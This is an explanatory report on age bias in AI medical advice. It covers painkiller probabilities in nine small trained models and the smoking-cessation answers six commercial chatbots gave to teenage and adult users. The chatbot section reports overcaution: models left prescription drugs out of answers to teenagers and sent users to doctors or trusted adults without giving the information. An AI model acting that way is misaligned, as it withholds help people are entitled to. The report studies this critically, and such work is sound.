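European Union law has a larger gap. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids age discrimination, but it binds only EU institutions and member states applying EU law. The detailed rules are in directives, which each country must write into its own law. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare, but the directive from the same year that covers age applies only to work, and even there it allows differences that an employer can objectively justify. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection from age discrimination to healthcare and other services, but the proposal needs every member state's agreement and stalled for years. An older patient in the EU who gets worse advice from a hospital's AI tool must therefore rely mainly on national law, which varies by country.

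## Painkiller probabilities for children, adults and the elderly in small trained models

Companies rarely disclose the text they use to train a chatbot, so if one suggests different drugs to old and young patients, outsiders cannot trace the difference to its source. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, avoided this problem by training nine small models on text they had chosen. The team works at M42, a healthcare company in Abu Dhabi, and presented the study that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They tested whether a patient's age, ethnicity or gender changed how likely each model was to name opioids and other painkillers.

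### Three designs and three collections of text

The team trained very small language models from scratch, using the network designs of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the newer Llama-3 and Mistral. These models share only their design with the well-known ones of the same names. The GPT-2 models had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the Llama models 141 million and the Mistral models 179 million.

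The team trained one model of each design on each of three collections of text, for nine models in all. Each model went through its collection once. The team built the first collection, HC4, for healthcare. It contains about 36 million documents and 89 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, consist mostly of ordinary web pages. The team cut each of these to 89 billion tokens so that every model learned from the same amount of text.

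HC4 consists almost entirely of scientific papers and abstracts, including some from fields such as physics and engineering. Clinical guidelines make up about 0.03% of it, and it includes no collections of prescriptions or hospital records. A model trained on HC4 has therefore learned how researchers write about patients, which may differ from how doctors treat them.

The nine models can only continue a passage of text, because they did not go through the further training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions. The test therefore had to give them text to continue.

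### From an exam question to a score

The cases came from MedQA, a set of more than 12,000 medical exam questions. The team kept those that mentioned pain in the first two sentences and removed any in which the patient had no pain, such as a case of painless swelling. They cut each case after the sentence that mentioned pain and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed", so that the next words would probably be a treatment.

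GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, then rewrote the cases for four age groups: child, young adult, middle-aged and elderly. The team also made a neutral prompt for each case by removing the age. They dropped cases that made no sense at one of the ages, such as those about pregnancy. That left 65 cases in five versions each, or 325 prompts. One case describes a woman with fever, chills and pain in the lower left of her abdomen. Its elderly version might begin with "An elderly woman", list the symptoms and end with "She was prescribed".

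For each prompt, the team calculated how likely the model was to continue with each of 19 drug names. Nine were opioids: oxycodone, morphine, hydromorphone, fentanyl, hydrocodone, codeine, methadone, tapentadol and meperidine. The other ten were two names each for paracetamol and aspirin, and one each for the NSAIDs diclofenac, ibuprofen, indomethacin, meloxicam, naproxen and celecoxib.

The team read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so they did not have to allow for sampling noise. The method can also detect changes in the probabilities of drugs that the model would almost never output.

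The next step was to compare each age version with the neutral version of the same case. For a drug m and an age group v, the team calculated:

R(m, v) = median over all cases i of P(m | vᵢ) ÷ P(m | cᵢ)

Here vᵢ is case i with the age stated and cᵢ is the same case without it. If a model gives "morphine" a probability of 0.08% after the elderly version of a case and 0.10% after the neutral version, the ratio for that case is 0.8. There are 65 cases, so the median is the 33rd ratio in order of size. A median below 1 means stating the age made the drug less likely in most cases.

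A median slightly above or below 1 could be due to chance, so the team applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the 65 changes by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the increases and decreases separately. If age has no effect, the two totals should be similar. A larger gap between them gives a smaller p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if age has no effect.

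Researchers often call a p-value below 0.05 significant, but running dozens of tests at that level is likely to produce some false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With nine opioids and four ages, there were 36 tests, so the threshold for each opioid was 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014. For the ten other names, it was 0.05 ÷ 40, or 0.00125. In the usual two-sided version of the test, an opioid would pass the threshold for an increase if increases made up at least about 73% of the rank total.

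The last step reduces all this to one number for each model, age group and class of drug, the Net Bias Prescription Score:

NBPS = M_over − M_under

Among drugs with a significant test result, M_over is the number with a median ratio above 1 and M_under is the number with a median ratio below 1. The score is M_over − M_under. In the Llama model trained on HC4, the child versions made six opioids significantly more likely and one less likely, while two did not change significantly, giving a score of 6 − 1 = +5. The elderly versions made one opioid significantly more likely and five less likely, giving 1 − 5 = −4. At least two of the nine opioids must therefore have become more likely for children and less likely for the elderly, since 6 + 5 is two more than nine.

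For a child, the Llama model trained on FineWeb makes one opioid more likely and five less likely, for a score of −4. The HC4 version has the same design and learned from the same amount of text, but it shifts towards opioids for a child.

### Results by age

These are the net scores for opioids, which can range from −9 to +9:

| Training text | Design | Child | Young adult | Middle-aged | Elderly |
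|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 | GPT-2 | +5 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| HC4 | Llama | +5 | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| HC4 | Mistral | +3 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| SlimPajama | GPT-2 | +1 | +2 | +7 | +3 |
| SlimPajama | Llama | +2 | +7 | +6 | 0 |
| SlimPajama | Mistral | +2 | +5 | +3 | +5 |
| FineWeb | GPT-2 | +1 | −1 | near 0 | +4 |
| FineWeb | Llama | −4 | +5 | −3 | 0 |
| FineWeb | Mistral | +1 | +4 | +5 | +1 |

The scores for the other painkillers can range from −10 to +10:

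| Training text | Design | Child | Young adult | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 | GPT-2 | +3 | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| HC4 | Llama | −1 | +2 | +8 | −2 |
| HC4 | Mistral | 0 | −1 | +5 | 0 |
| SlimPajama | GPT-2 | +8 | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| SlimPajama | Llama | +2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| SlimPajama | Mistral | +2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| FineWeb | GPT-2 | 0 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| FineWeb | Llama | −1 | +2 | +5 | +7 |
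| FineWeb | Mistral | +2 | +2 | +6 | +6 |

The patient's stated age clearly affected these models' painkiller probabilities. Of the 684 tests summarised in the two tables (nine models, four ages and 19 drug names), about 71% were significant after the correction, far more than chance would have produced.

The HC4 models are the most consistent with each other on opioids. All three lean towards opioids for children and away from them for the elderly, and in two of the three the score falls steadily with age. Maslenkova and colleagues describe the shift for elderly patients as strong. That description fits Llama better than the other two models, in which five opioids became less likely for the elderly but three became more likely.

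The web-trained models show no such decline. All six score zero or higher on opioids for the elderly, and the three SlimPajama models have fairly high scores for the middle-aged. The second table has less of a pattern, although eight of the nine models lean towards non-opioid painkillers for middle-aged patients.

Each score compares a patient of a stated age with one of no stated age, so a positive score does not mean that a model favours that age group over the others. For example, the GPT-2 model trained on SlimPajama scores +1 on opioids for children but +7 for the middle-aged, so it would be misleading to describe it as biased towards giving children opioids. Nearly three-quarters of the 72 scores are positive, which means that mentioning almost any age tends to make painkillers more likely. This may be partly because a passage that opens with the patient's age looks more like a real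 case report, where a drug name often follows the word "prescribed".

### What the training text can explain

The study's design allows comparisons between models that differ mainly in their training text. Of the nine models, the three trained on HC4 have the three lowest probabilities for opioids for the elderly and the three highest for children. If the training text made no difference, these three models would take the three lowest places in any one column by chance about once in 84 times.

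This is reasonable evidence that the text matters, but it is weaker than it looks. Such a pattern could appear in 48 places across both tables (eight columns, three collections of text, and the top or bottom of each), so chance alone would produce about 0.5 patterns on average, compared with the two found.

The training text cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same text often have different scores. On FineWeb, the models' opioid scores for children are +1, −4 and +1. For middle-aged patients, the Llama model's score is −3 and the Mistral model's is +5. Maslenkova and colleagues suggest that details of the models' designs might explain such gaps, but they did not investigate this.

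The apparent effect of the design could also be luck in training. A model starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same design and text end up slightly different. Three runs of each Llama model agree closely on a general measure of how well it predicts text, but there are no such repeats for the age scores. If a second run of Llama on FineWeb gave +1 for children instead of −4, the apparent effect would disappear.

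The content of medical papers might explain the HC4 pattern, but the study did not test this. Researchers have published many warnings about opioids in older people, who are more prone to sedation and falls, and a model could learn from these to name opioids less often for the elderly. However, papers also warn about codeine in children, and the HC4 models became more likely to name opioids for children. A small model may learn mainly that "child" and "codeine" appear close together, which they do in warnings as well as recommendations. Papers on children's pain after surgery, where morphine and fentanyl are standard drugs, could also make the models more likely to name opioids for children. Testing these explanations would require removing one kind of paper from HC4, retraining the models and checking whether the scores changed.

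The HC4 scores also differ from what doctors prescribe. The managed-care journal AJMC (2026) reported that patients under 18 accounted for 0.4% of long-term opioid use episodes in the United States in 2015 and 0.1% in 2023. By subtraction, people aged 55 and over accounted for roughly two-thirds in 2023. The comparison is loose because long-term use is different from a single prescription in an emergency department. Even so, a model that had learned this pattern would probably favour opioids less for children and more for older patients, and the HC4 models do the reverse.

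The SlimPajama models match actual practice a little better. Maslenkova and colleagues cite a study of one hospital emergency department in which middle-aged patients were among those more likely to receive opioids, and these models have opioid scores of +7, +6 and +3 for that group. The match may be a coincidence, since the FineWeb models were also trained on web pages and their scores for middle-aged patients are inconsistent.

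*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) measures how demographic words change the probability of language about a patient's behaviour and character in ClinicalBERT, a model trained on notes from a US hospital. It attributes the bias mainly to the model amplifying associations, not to the training text itself. The audit does not cover drug choice, but if the same thing happens with painkillers, a developer could balance the ages in the training text and still get a model that reacts too strongly to age.

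### What the net score hides

The most serious weakness of the Net Bias Prescription Score is that it counts drugs regardless of how much their probabilities change. Suppose that stating "elderly" raises the probability of ibuprofen by 2% of its former value in all 65 cases. The Wilcoxon test would give a p-value of around one in 400 billion, because every change goes in the same direction. Ibuprofen would add one to the score, as much as if its probability had tripled.

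Even a tripling of a drug's probability might not matter, because a drug that goes from one chance in 100,000 to three would still almost never appear in the model's text. The paper reports no absolute probabilities. Its ratios make rare and common drugs comparable, but a doctor would also want to know how often the suggested drug changes, which the paper doesn't report.

The score also depends on the number of cases. With 650 cases instead of 65, smaller changes would pass the threshold, and the same model's scores could move further from zero. It would therefore be unwise to compare scores across studies with different numbers of cases or drugs.

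Net scores can understate how much a model reacts to a child's age, because increases and decreases cancel out. In the GPT-2 model trained on SlimPajama, the child versions made five opioids more likely and four less likely. The score is only +1, even though every opioid on the list changed significantly. The Mistral model trained on HC4 scores 0 for children on the other painkillers, with four names more likely and four less likely.

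Those cancelled changes could be medically important. For a child in severe pain, a shift from codeine to morphine would be consistent with the US drug regulator's warning and the reverse shift would go against it, but neither would add to the score. The tables of age results do not name the drugs whose probabilities rose or fell, so they don't show which kind of change took place.

Listing a drug under two names also distorts the score, though to a lesser extent. If a model becomes less likely to mention paracetamol, the probabilities of both "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" may fall, and the score drops by two for one drug. Changes for aspirin are also hard to interpret, because it can be a heart treatment as well as a painkiller. Some MedQA cases are about chest pain, and a model that names aspirin more often for an elderly man with chest pain may be responding to the risk of a heart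 attack.

Cutting the cases short makes this problem worse because it removes sentences that might have described an examination, test results or other illnesses, leaving the patient's age as one of the few clues to the diagnosis. Pain in the lower left abdomen with a fever often means diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, in an older adult, but seldom in a child. A model could reasonably assign different probabilities to treatments for these two patients, and its painkiller probabilities would then change because the likely diagnosis changed.

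The method also counts a drug only if its name comes right after "prescribed", so it misses continuations such as "a short course of ibuprofen". Doctors often adjust for age by giving a smaller dose of the same opioid, which the method cannot detect because it doesn't measure doses.

No clinician judged which of the changes were right. Maslenkova and colleagues call a rise in probability from the neutral prompt "overprescription" and a fall "underprescription", but the patient's age may justify either change. A model that scores zero at every age could also be failing to make adjustments that it should make.

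A clinical judgment would make the −4 for the elderly much more informative. If the five opioids that fell included meperidine, which the Beers Criteria advise older adults to avoid, that part of the change was justified. But if the cases involved broken bones and the model had become less likely to suggest treating an old person's pain, the change matched a known failing of emergency departments. For the elderly, the model also became less likely to name four of the ten other painkillers and more likely to name two. It is therefore hard to argue that the model shifted towards safer painkillers for older patients, although it might have given more probability to other kinds of treatment.

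The scores for children are equally unclear because the paper does not give the wording of the age versions. "Child" could mean a patient aged 4 or 15, and the advice on codeine differs between those ages. A useful follow-up would state exact ages, report the change for each drug separately, and have pharmacists mark in advance which drugs should become more or less likely in each case.

### Small models and the systems of 2026

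The nine models were weak even by the standards of their time. The paper prints three continuations of a case about a 39-year-old man with chest pain and nausea. He gets an antibiotic from the Llama model trained on HC4, an intravenous sedative from the FineWeb version, and "a prescription for a heart-lung transplant" from the SlimPajama version. The models had learned the form of a medical case but very little medicine, so their age effects are more likely to reflect which words tend to appear together than knowledge of how age changes a drug's risk.

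Current chatbots are far larger than these models, and developers train them further to follow instructions and give safe answers. They can also consider facts such as kidney function and explain why they rule out a drug. The scores in the tables therefore can't be used to estimate what a chatbot would suggest to an 8-year-old or an 80-year-old.

Maslenkova and colleagues suggest that some of the sensitivity to demographic labels might shrink in larger models. That is plausible for the crudest word associations, but size alone may not help. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested whether size was linked to social bias in models that mostly had tens of billions of parameters, with at least 14 billion in its main group. It covered gender, race and religion on five sets of test questions, for 15 combinations in all. When a prompt presented two groups side by side, larger models showed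 more bias in all 15, and the link was statistically significant in nine. When a prompt presented one group alone, which is closer to the painkiller test, the link was significant in only one, again with more bias in larger models.

Those tests measured stereotypes but did not cover age or medicine. They also compared models from different companies, so the models differed in more than size. Still, the tests give little reason to expect an unjustified age effect to disappear in larger models. Some age effects should even become stronger, because a model that knows more pharmacology should distinguish more sharply between children and adults for codeine.

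Testing how model size affects these age differences would require training models of increasing size on the same text and comparing each model's differences with clinical guidance. Maslenkova and colleagues leave this work to the organisations that train large models, because few others can afford the computing power.

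## What chatbots tell teenagers and adults about drugs for stopping smoking

The nine models in the painkiller study were far too weak to serve as chatbots. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models how to stop smoking. The team works at George Washington University, and the paper appeared in October 2026 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

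Smoking is a convenient subject because US guidance for adults is clear. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Tobacco Smoking Cessation in Adults, Including Pregnant Persons* (2021) recommends counselling and drug treatment for all adults who use tobacco and are not pregnant. The Task Force is updating this guidance, but the current version does not distinguish between smokers aged 21, 40 and 68.

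The FDA has approved three kinds of drug to help people stop smoking. Nicotine replacement, such as patches and gum, supplies nicotine without the smoke, and adults can buy most forms without a prescription. Varenicline is a prescription tablet that partly stimulates the brain's nicotine receptors, which eases cravings and makes cigarettes less rewarding. Bupropion is a prescription antidepressant that also reduces cravings.

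### Twelve users and four questions

Yousefi and colleagues wrote short self-descriptions for twelve imaginary users, three at each of four ages: 16, 21, 40 and 68. At each age, one user was a novice, one had read about the subject and one claimed expertise. The 40-year-olds, for example, included an office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years and a lung specialist who smoked in secret. The age given was the user's own, whereas in the painkiller study it was a patient's.

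The team put each self-description before each of four questions: how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. Gummies and necklaces are not approved treatments.

They ran every combination of model, user and question five times with a set of added instructions and five times without, which gives 6 models × 12 users × 4 questions × 2 conditions × 5 runs = 2,880 answers. They collected the answers in April and May 2026 through the companies' APIs, which software developers use to build models into their own products.

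A program then searched each answer for set words and phrases. It recorded whether the answer named a prescription drug for quitting, and how many of seven topics it mentioned: nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit-lines and stopping "cold turkey" (all at once, without help). It also recorded a "redirect" if the answer contained any of ten phrases such as "talk to your doctor" or "tell a trusted adult".

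### How often each model named prescription drugs

The mention rate is the share of answers that name a drug, for whatever reason. These are the rates for prescription drugs without the added instructions:

| Model | Age 16 | Age 21 | Age 40 | Age 68 | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 70% | 78% | 88% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 48 |
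| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 78% | 90% | 85% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 37% | 65% | 75% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 83% | 88% | 88% | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 45 |

Each percentage is based on 60 answers. GPT-5.5 named a prescription drug in 13 of 60 answers to teenagers, 53 of 60 to 40-year-olds and 53 of 60 to 68-year-olds. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates, so they can differ by a point from the result of subtracting the table's rounded percentages.

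All six models had their lowest rate at age 16. If the models treated all four groups of users alike, each would have its lowest rate for the teenagers about one time in four, and six independent models would all do so about once in 4,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. This doesn't prove that age was the cause, because the teenagers' self-descriptions differed from the adults' in other ways.

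Apart from prescription drugs, the models' answers to teenagers covered about as much as their answers to adults. GPT-5.5 gave an average of 4.40 of the seven facts when the stated age was 16 and 5.08 when it was 40, and prescription drugs account for nearly all of that difference. Claude Sonnet's answers to teenagers contained only 0.30 fewer facts than its fullest answers to adults. That gap is smaller than the one for prescription drugs alone, so the model must have given teenagers slightly more of the other facts.

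Of the six models, all but GPT-5.5 gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. In both Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, claiming expertise lowered the number of facts a user received more than being 16 did. Claude Sonnet averaged 4.17 facts for novices and 2.74 for experts. In one run it gave the lung specialist two of the seven facts and the 16-year-old novice three. Perhaps the models leave out basics that an expert would be expected to know, but a doctor who smokes in secret may never have looked into treatment for himself.

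### Redirects to a doctor or a trusted adult

The age group that models most often referred to someone else varied by model. GPT-5.5 referred teenagers most often, though it referred users in only 7% of all its answers. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro referred 68-year-olds most often, in 45% and 72% of answers to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall rate, at 50%. All six models referred novices more often than experts. Claude Haiku, for example, referred novices in 61% of answers and experts in 9%.

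Yousefi and colleagues describe a redirect as sending the user to an authority instead of answering, but their program checked only for a phrase such as "talk to your doctor". An answer that gave all seven facts and ended with that phrase would count as a redirect. Most of Claude Sonnet's redirects of 68-year-olds must have been in answers that also gave information. It named a prescription drug in 97% of its answers to them and redirected them in 45%, so at least 42% of the answers did both. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives at least 47%.

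An older smoker who wants varenicline has to see a prescriber anyway. Patients with severe kidney disease need a lower dose of varenicline, and bupropion can cause seizures and interacts with several common medicines. Sending a 68-year-old to a doctor is good advice if the answer also describes the options. A referral without that information is more worrying. Claude Sonnet, for example, told the 16-year-old novice to talk to a trusted adult or a school nurse and named no prescription drug.

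### US guidance for smokers under 18

The US Preventive Services Task Force's adult guidance starts at 18. For younger smokers, its *Primary Care Interventions for Prevention and Cessation of Tobacco Use* (April 2020) concludes that the evidence is insufficient to recommend for or against any treatment to help them quit, and it leaves doctors to use their own judgment.

The verdict covers counselling as well as drugs. In nine trials of counselling with 2,516 young people, 80.6% of those counselled were still smoking at the end, compared with 84.1% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance. Three trials tested drugs in 788 young people, and none found that the drugs raised quit rates. In the one trial of nicotine replacement, about 95% of each group were still smoking after a year. All these trials were small, so they could have missed a real benefit.

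The panel considers the harms of counselling small at most, but found too little evidence to judge the harms of the drugs. This difference in safety evidence is a sound reason for a chatbot to suggest counselling to a teenager first, even though neither treatment has a proven benefit at that age.

The FDA has not approved any drug to help under-18s quit smoking. Varenicline's label states that it is not indicated at 16 and under, because nobody has shown that it works in that group. Bupropion carries the FDA's most prominent kind of warning, about suicidal thoughts in children, teenagers and young adults. Even so, the American Academy of Pediatrics lets its members consider drug treatment for teenagers who want to quit and are moderately or severely dependent. Giving varenicline to a 16-year-old is therefore more like giving a child tramadol before 2017, when it was unapproved for children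 but not ruled out, than like giving a child codeine today.

The age-conditional standard requires the same advice for teenagers and adults only where the guidance is the same, so a model may recommend these drugs less readily to a 16-year-old than to an adult. But the guidance does not justify omitting any mention of them. A good answer could explain that varenicline helps many adults, that the FDA has not approved it for people under 18, and that a doctor might still consider it for a heavily dependent teenager.

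### The varenicline trial

The one notable new trial since 2020 tested varenicline in young people who vape. Mass General Brigham's *Smoking Cessation Drug Varenicline Helps Young Adults Quit Vaping* describes the results. Researchers at this Boston hospital group randomly assigned 261 people aged 16 to 25 to one of three treatments for 12 weeks. One group took varenicline, had weekly counselling and could use a text-message support service. The second had the same support with placebo pills, and the third had only the text messages. The researchers used saliva tests to check participants' reports that they had stopped vaping.

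| Treatment | Not vaping at 12 weeks | Not vaping at 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Varenicline, counselling and texts | 51% | 28% |
| Placebo, counselling and texts | 14% | 7% |
| Texts only | 6% | 4% |

Both the varenicline and placebo groups had counselling, so the difference between them should be due to the drug. The benefit was large, although nearly half of those who had quit on varenicline were vaping again three months after treatment ended.

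Yousefi and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that the position on teenagers is shifting, and they place their 16-year-old novice within the population it studied. That fit is doubtful, because the user describes starting with vapes and now smoking cigarettes too. In *Cannabis Use and Nicotine Vaping Cessation Outcomes*, Gilman, Cather and colleagues (2025) write that participants in the same trial vaped at least five days a week and reported that they had never smoked regularly. Their average age was 21.5, with a standard deviation of two years, so probably only a few were under 18.

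The review *Vaping cessation interventions* also notes that the trial's results may not apply to people who both vape and smoke. All participants came through a single site, and they could earn up to $570 for completing assessments, plus a dollar for each dose they took on video. Teenagers with an ordinary prescription would probably take their pills less reliably.

Other trials leave it unclear whether varenicline helps teenage smokers quit. *Smoking cessation in adolescents and effective strategies* describes a pooled analysis of five trials with 717 people aged 12 to 26 who smoked or vaped. Those who took varenicline were about twice as likely to quit as those who took a placebo or another drug. But the effect was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when the analysis included only adolescents or only cigarette smokers. *Interventions for quitting vaping* combines two placebo-controlled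 trials of varenicline with 315 participants and rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

The trial makes it harder to defend not mentioning varenicline to a 17-year-old who vapes, but it doesn't justify telling a 16-year-old who smokes that the drug works at that age. For teenagers who smoke, the Task Force's conclusion that the evidence is insufficient still seems right.

### Naming a drug and recommending it

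The scoring program counted a drug as mentioned whether the answer recommended it or warned against it. "Ask your doctor for varenicline" and "varenicline is not approved at your age" both counted. A model that recommended varenicline to every teenager would therefore have the same 100% mention rate as one that named it each time only to explain why doctors seldom prescribe it to under-18s.

Low mention rates are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 named no prescription drug in 47 of its 60 answers to teenagers, but in some of those it may have told them that medicines exist and that a doctor could advise on them. Such an answer is much better than one that leaves out medicines, but the program would score both as zero. Yousefi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the gap as proof of unfairness or assuming that medical caution explains all of it. They did not check the program's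 scores against human readers, and they consider that check the most important next step.

The test also covers only the first answer in a conversation. A teenager who then asked whether any medicine could help might well be given the names of the drugs, but someone who has never heard of varenicline may not think to ask.

### Smoking history and the adult ages

The users differed in more than age. The 40-year-old office manager smoked a pack a day, and the retired postal worker had smoked for most of his life. The 21-year-old novice had taken up smoking at parties and could not stop. Of the three 16-year-olds, only the novice said that he smoked. One of the others had studied nicotine addiction for a class project, and the third volunteered at a clinic for people trying to quit. Either of these two could be asking out of interest or for somebody else, which could make a model less likely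 to discuss prescriptions.

GPT-5.5's answers suggest that smoking history did matter. Its mention rate was low for all three teenagers, but also noticeably low for the party smoker, who was 21. This has some medical basis. The US Public Health Service's 2008 guideline recommended drug treatment for smokers in general but made an exception for light smokers, because there wasn't enough evidence on them.

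The three adult ages provide a cleaner test than the teenage ones because the Task Force gives the same advice for all adults. GPT-5.5, Grok and Claude Sonnet were fairly consistent, naming a prescription drug at rates that varied by no more than five points between ages 21 and 68. The spread was 12 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 18 for Claude Haiku and 38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which named a prescription drug in 37% of answers at 21 and 75% at 68. The warning on bupropion covers young adults, but it doesn't justify leaving out varenicline. Unless the difference in smoking history explains it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower rate at 21 is unjustified, and more clearly so than any difference in the teenage results.

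To help separate the effect of age from that of smoking history, a researcher could send a chatbot the message "I'm 16 and I've smoked ten cigarettes a day for two years", then change only the 16 to 21, 40 or 68. A two-year smoking history is possible at all these ages, though unusual at 68.

### The factual-floor prompt

Yousefi and colleagues also tested a short system prompt (instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message) as a remedy. The prompt sets a factual floor, a fixed set of medical facts that every user should receive when relevant. The model can still adapt its tone, vocabulary and examples to the user.

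The prompt requires the model to name nicotine replacement products and both prescription drugs, with their brand names, and to cover withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. It forbids the model to leave out drug names because the user seems young, to shorten an answer because the user seems young or inexpert, or to refer the user to an authority instead of answering.

The table below shows each measure without and then with the prompt. The fact counts leave out the pregnancy question.

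| Model | Drug mentions at 16 | Largest age gap (points) | Facts out of 7 | Redirects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% → 100% | 32 → 7 | 4.10 → 4.66 | 32% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% → 97% | 48 → 2 | 3.71 → 5.08 | 19% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 93% | 43 → 2 | 5.01 → 5.14 | 50% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% → 87% | 60 → 10 | 4.41 → 5.77 | 47% → 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% → 83% | 67 → 5 | 4.86 → 6.05 | 7% → 0% |
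| Grok 4.3 | 55% → 75% | 45 → 10 | 6.14 → 5.53 | 26% → 5% |

The age gap fell to 10 points or less in every model and no longer consistently disadvantaged teenagers. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 had their lowest rates at age 68. The models evidently had information about the drugs all along and could name them to a teenager when told to.

The prompt combines several instructions, so the study can't show which of them closed the gap. An instruction to name varenicline and bupropion in every relevant answer would probably have been enough, without any mention of age.

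Grok was the only model that gave fewer facts with the prompt. Its average answer shrank from 622 words to 296. Mentions of stopping cold turkey fell from 56% of answers to 4%. The team intended this, since the prompt also forbids methods without good evidence, but the score still counts cold turkey as one of the seven facts, so Grok lost points for following instructions. Mentions of health risks also fell, from 83% to 63%, although the prompt includes an explicit instruction to mention them. That was a real loss, but smaller than the drop in the total score.

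The more serious problem is that the prompt sets the same minimum for answers at every age. Given this prompt, Claude Sonnet told the 16-year-old novice that nicotine patches, gum and lozenges are FDA-approved options, and that varenicline and bupropion roughly double quit rates. The approval does not cover 16-year-olds, and the doubling comes from research on adults. The paper prints only part of the answer, so a caveat may follow, but the prompt contains no instruction to add one. A teenager who read only those lines would be misinformed.

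Yousefi and colleagues accept that a sound floor would have to account for age. For users under 18, the prompt could tell the model to name the drugs, say that the FDA has not approved them for that age, and explain when a doctor might still consider one. The fall in redirects would also need another look, because a teenager who might need a prescription should be told to see a doctor.

### The pregnancy exception

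The prompt sets the same minimum for all users except those who are pregnant. Its instructions for pregnant users are not to recommend nicotine replacement or prescription drugs, and to suggest behavioural support and a healthcare provider instead.

Without the prompt, the models named prescription drugs in 62 to 90% of their answers to the pregnancy question. Gemini 2.5 Pro named them in 48% of all its answers, so it named them in at most about 44% of its answers to the other three questions. It therefore mentioned the drugs more often for pregnancy, where the evidence is weakest, than in its other answers. Yousefi and colleagues say all six models recommended the drugs to pregnant users, but a mention rate alone can't establish that, because some mentions may have been warnings.

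With the prompt, the rate at which Grok named the drugs to pregnant users fell from 90% to 12%. The other five models still named them but advised against taking them in pregnancy. The team read a sample of these answers and found none that recommended a prescription drug. Someone looking only at the mention rates would conclude that Grok obeyed the exception and that Claude Haiku, at 90%, ignored it.

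The exception also explains why, with the prompt, Grok's mention rate fell from about 100% to between 75% and 85% at the three adult ages. A quarter of the answers concern pregnancy. If Grok named the drugs in 12% of those and in 78% of all answers, it must have named them in practically every answer to the other three questions, so it did not narrow the age gap by telling adults less about quitting in general.

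The Task Force gives very similar advice on drugs for pregnant women and teenagers, judging the evidence insufficient in both cases. It found no studies of varenicline or bupropion for quitting in pregnancy, and it encourages doctors to consider how dependent on tobacco the woman is and decide with her. Yet the prompt forbids the model to recommend the drugs in pregnancy, while for a 16-year-old it requires the model to name them without specifying whether to recommend them. A developer could defend extra caution in pregnancy because of the risk to the fetus, but the Task Force's guidance alone does not support such a sharp contrast.

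### Whether companies' rules for teenagers explain the gap

Some of the gap could be deliberate. In December 2025, a few months before the team collected the chatbots' answers, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encouraging them to seek offline support from people they trust. It lists "dangerous activities and substances" among the subjects that call for extra care.

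GPT-5.5's behaviour fits these principles. It had the largest age gap of the six models, and it redirected teenagers more than adults. A model trained to be careful about substances with young users could easily also be cautious about medicines for quitting them, even though withholding those medicines makes quitting harder. OpenAI also wants its models to treat teenagers "like teens", without condescension, and its announcement contains no instruction to conceal a treatment.

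OpenAI's other protections probably did not affect the test. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the hours when the person is active and how long the account has existed. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage safeguards by default. Age prediction works on consumer accounts, but Yousefi and colleagues used the API, which had no account history to examine. The announcement lists protections against content such as gore, sexual role play and risky viral challenges, but does not mention medicines.

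A teenager using ChatGPT today may get a different answer from those in the study. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI announced a separate version for anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 or whom its system judges to be under 18. It also began publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive subjects with teenagers, including age-restricted goods. Cigarettes are age-restricted, so it would be useful to know whether these tests also check that a model still helps a teenager who wants to quit smoking.

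The gap appears in models from four companies, so one company's rules can't explain it. The other companies may have similar policies. When Google opened its chatbot to teenagers in 2023, for instance, it added safeguards against showing them illegal or age-restricted substances. But a model could also learn the pattern from its training data without any such rule, because most writing about varenicline concerns adults, and advice for young smokers tends to mention parents and school nurses. The training data may also include the fact that the FDA has not approved these drugs for under-18s.

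Claude Sonnet and Grok named prescription drugs in about half of their answers for a stated age of 16 and in nearly all of them for 21, 40 and 68. This pattern fits a rule or medical guideline with a limit at 18. In Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate kept rising between 21 and 68. A policy for under-18s can't explain the rise after 21, so these two models were probably also responding to smoking history or to a general association between age and medication.

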